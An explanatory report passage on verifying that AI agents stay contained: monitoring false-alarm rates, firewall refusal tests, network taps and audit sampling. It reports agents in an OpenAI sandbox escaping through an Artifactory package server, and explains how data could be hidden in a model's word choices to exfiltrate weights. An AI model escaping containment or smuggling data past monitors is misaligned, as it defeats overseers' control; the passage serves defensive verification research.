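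AEGIS raised no false alarms during 42 harmless actions. Even if those actions were independent and typical, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7% per action. A coding agent may take thousands of actions a day, so the customer would want a much longer trial.

The researchers acknowledge that the guarantee is only as strong as the profile. The coding agent has to read the source code and send parts of it to the model provider, so an attacker who made it send the same files to the same service, within the data limit, would not violate the profile. A strict limit at least restricts how much the attacker could take.

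AEGIS also assumes that the kernel and the collector are sound. In the OpenAI incident, an agent with root access could have attacked both. Before that, AEGIS might have recorded the connections to Artifactory, but its comparison between agents covers shared files, not notes on a web server. It would probably have detected the attempted direct connection, because it records attempts as well as successful connections.

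### Test connections that should fail

Refusal tests attempt forbidden connections from inside the sandbox, so they cover even the parts of the network path that nobody has measured. Each attempt takes only a few packets. METR's Hawk does not yet run these tests automatically.

A useful firewall test should try a permitted connection as well as a forbidden one, because on a broken network the forbidden connection would fail even without a firewall. The tester should also control the forbidden destination and check for incoming packets there. If a firewall lets packets out but blocks the replies, the connection fails from inside the sandbox even though data has left.

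For random destinations, the chance of finding a fault is easy to calculate. If the firewall wrongly permits a fraction f of all addresses, n random tests will find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − f)^n

With f = 1%, 300 tests have a 95% chance of success. If the operator has opened a single secret address among four billion, even a million tests have only about a 0.02% chance. Refusal tests are therefore good at finding a firewall that isn't working, but reachability analysis is better at finding one bad rule. A dishonest operator could also recognise the tests and block only those connections, so the customer's attempts should look like the agent's normal traffic and come at unpredictable times.

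A test that only tried direct connections would have passed in OpenAI's sandbox, because those connections did fail. To find the path through the package server, Artifactory, the tester would have had to attack it as the agents did. OpenAI now plans to have its own models attack its research environments regularly, and to add automated probes that check whether the controls still work. It argues that checking security properties once is not enough, because small changes over days or weeks can combine to open a gap.

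Such testing can find routes that nobody thought to include in an analysis. But it takes far more effort than sending a few packets, and the testing agents must themselves be securely contained. A failed attack shows only that this tester did not find a way out.

### Network taps

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable without relying on the computers at either end. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes tapping every cable that connects an AI data centre to the outside world in order to check international agreements on AI. The taps hash the traffic itself, so they provide evidence of what left the data centre rather than of the rules meant to restrict it.

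The process has four steps:

1. A gateway device overwrites packet fields in which the operator could hide data, and sends packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries little information.
2. The device hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the auditor, while the operator stores the data.
3. Later, the auditor picks some of the hashes, and the operator must supply the matching data to a secure facility.
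4. The facility reruns the AI workload to check that it produces the same traffic.

Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre, give each side a copy of the signals to check. When the device needs random values, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data centre with 100,000 AI processors would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes of outgoing data a year. The disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost. The storage estimate is deliberately high, and compression or larger packets would reduce it considerably. Nobody has yet built and tested the complete device.

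Even with the taps in place, an operator could hide data in the choice of words that a model produces, because rerunning the model does not always give exactly the same output. Cankaya and colleagues put this at about 0.1 bits per token, a token being a short piece of text. For 200,000 processors that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, the total is

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

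which is enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the model's calculations exactly repeatable would close most of this gap.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses taps as the standard source of evidence in a larger system. It assumes that rival governments will not trust each other's chips or those of commercial suppliers, so it avoids relying on TEEs. Instead, three sets of computers from different suppliers check the data and must agree before they release a result. Guards, sensors and inspections must ensure that no cable bypasses the taps.

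Cankaya argues that the auditor needs to check only a random sample, because a cheat who wants to stay hidden cannot afford to be caught once. Cheating does not pay if

probability of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain

The whole system is meant to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. Unsettled questions include what traffic crosses a data centre's boundary and how to send an alarm that neither side can suppress.

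The coding agent's customer can't attach a tap to a public cloud, so the cloud provider would have to install and operate it. Storing the data would take little space, since an agent that sends 1 GB a day would need 365 GB a year, and one 32-byte hash for each megabyte would add 32 KB a day. But most of what the agent sends is encrypted requests to a remote model. The operator would have to keep the encryption keys so that the customer could read the requests later, and nobody could rerun the agent to check that its requests contained no hidden message.

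The tap's location also matters. A tap between OpenAI's sandbox and Artifactory would have recorded only traffic to a permitted destination, while one on Artifactory's own internet connection would have captured the escape. But if that tap sent out only hashes, nobody would have noticed the escape until an auditor asked for the data that had been hashed.
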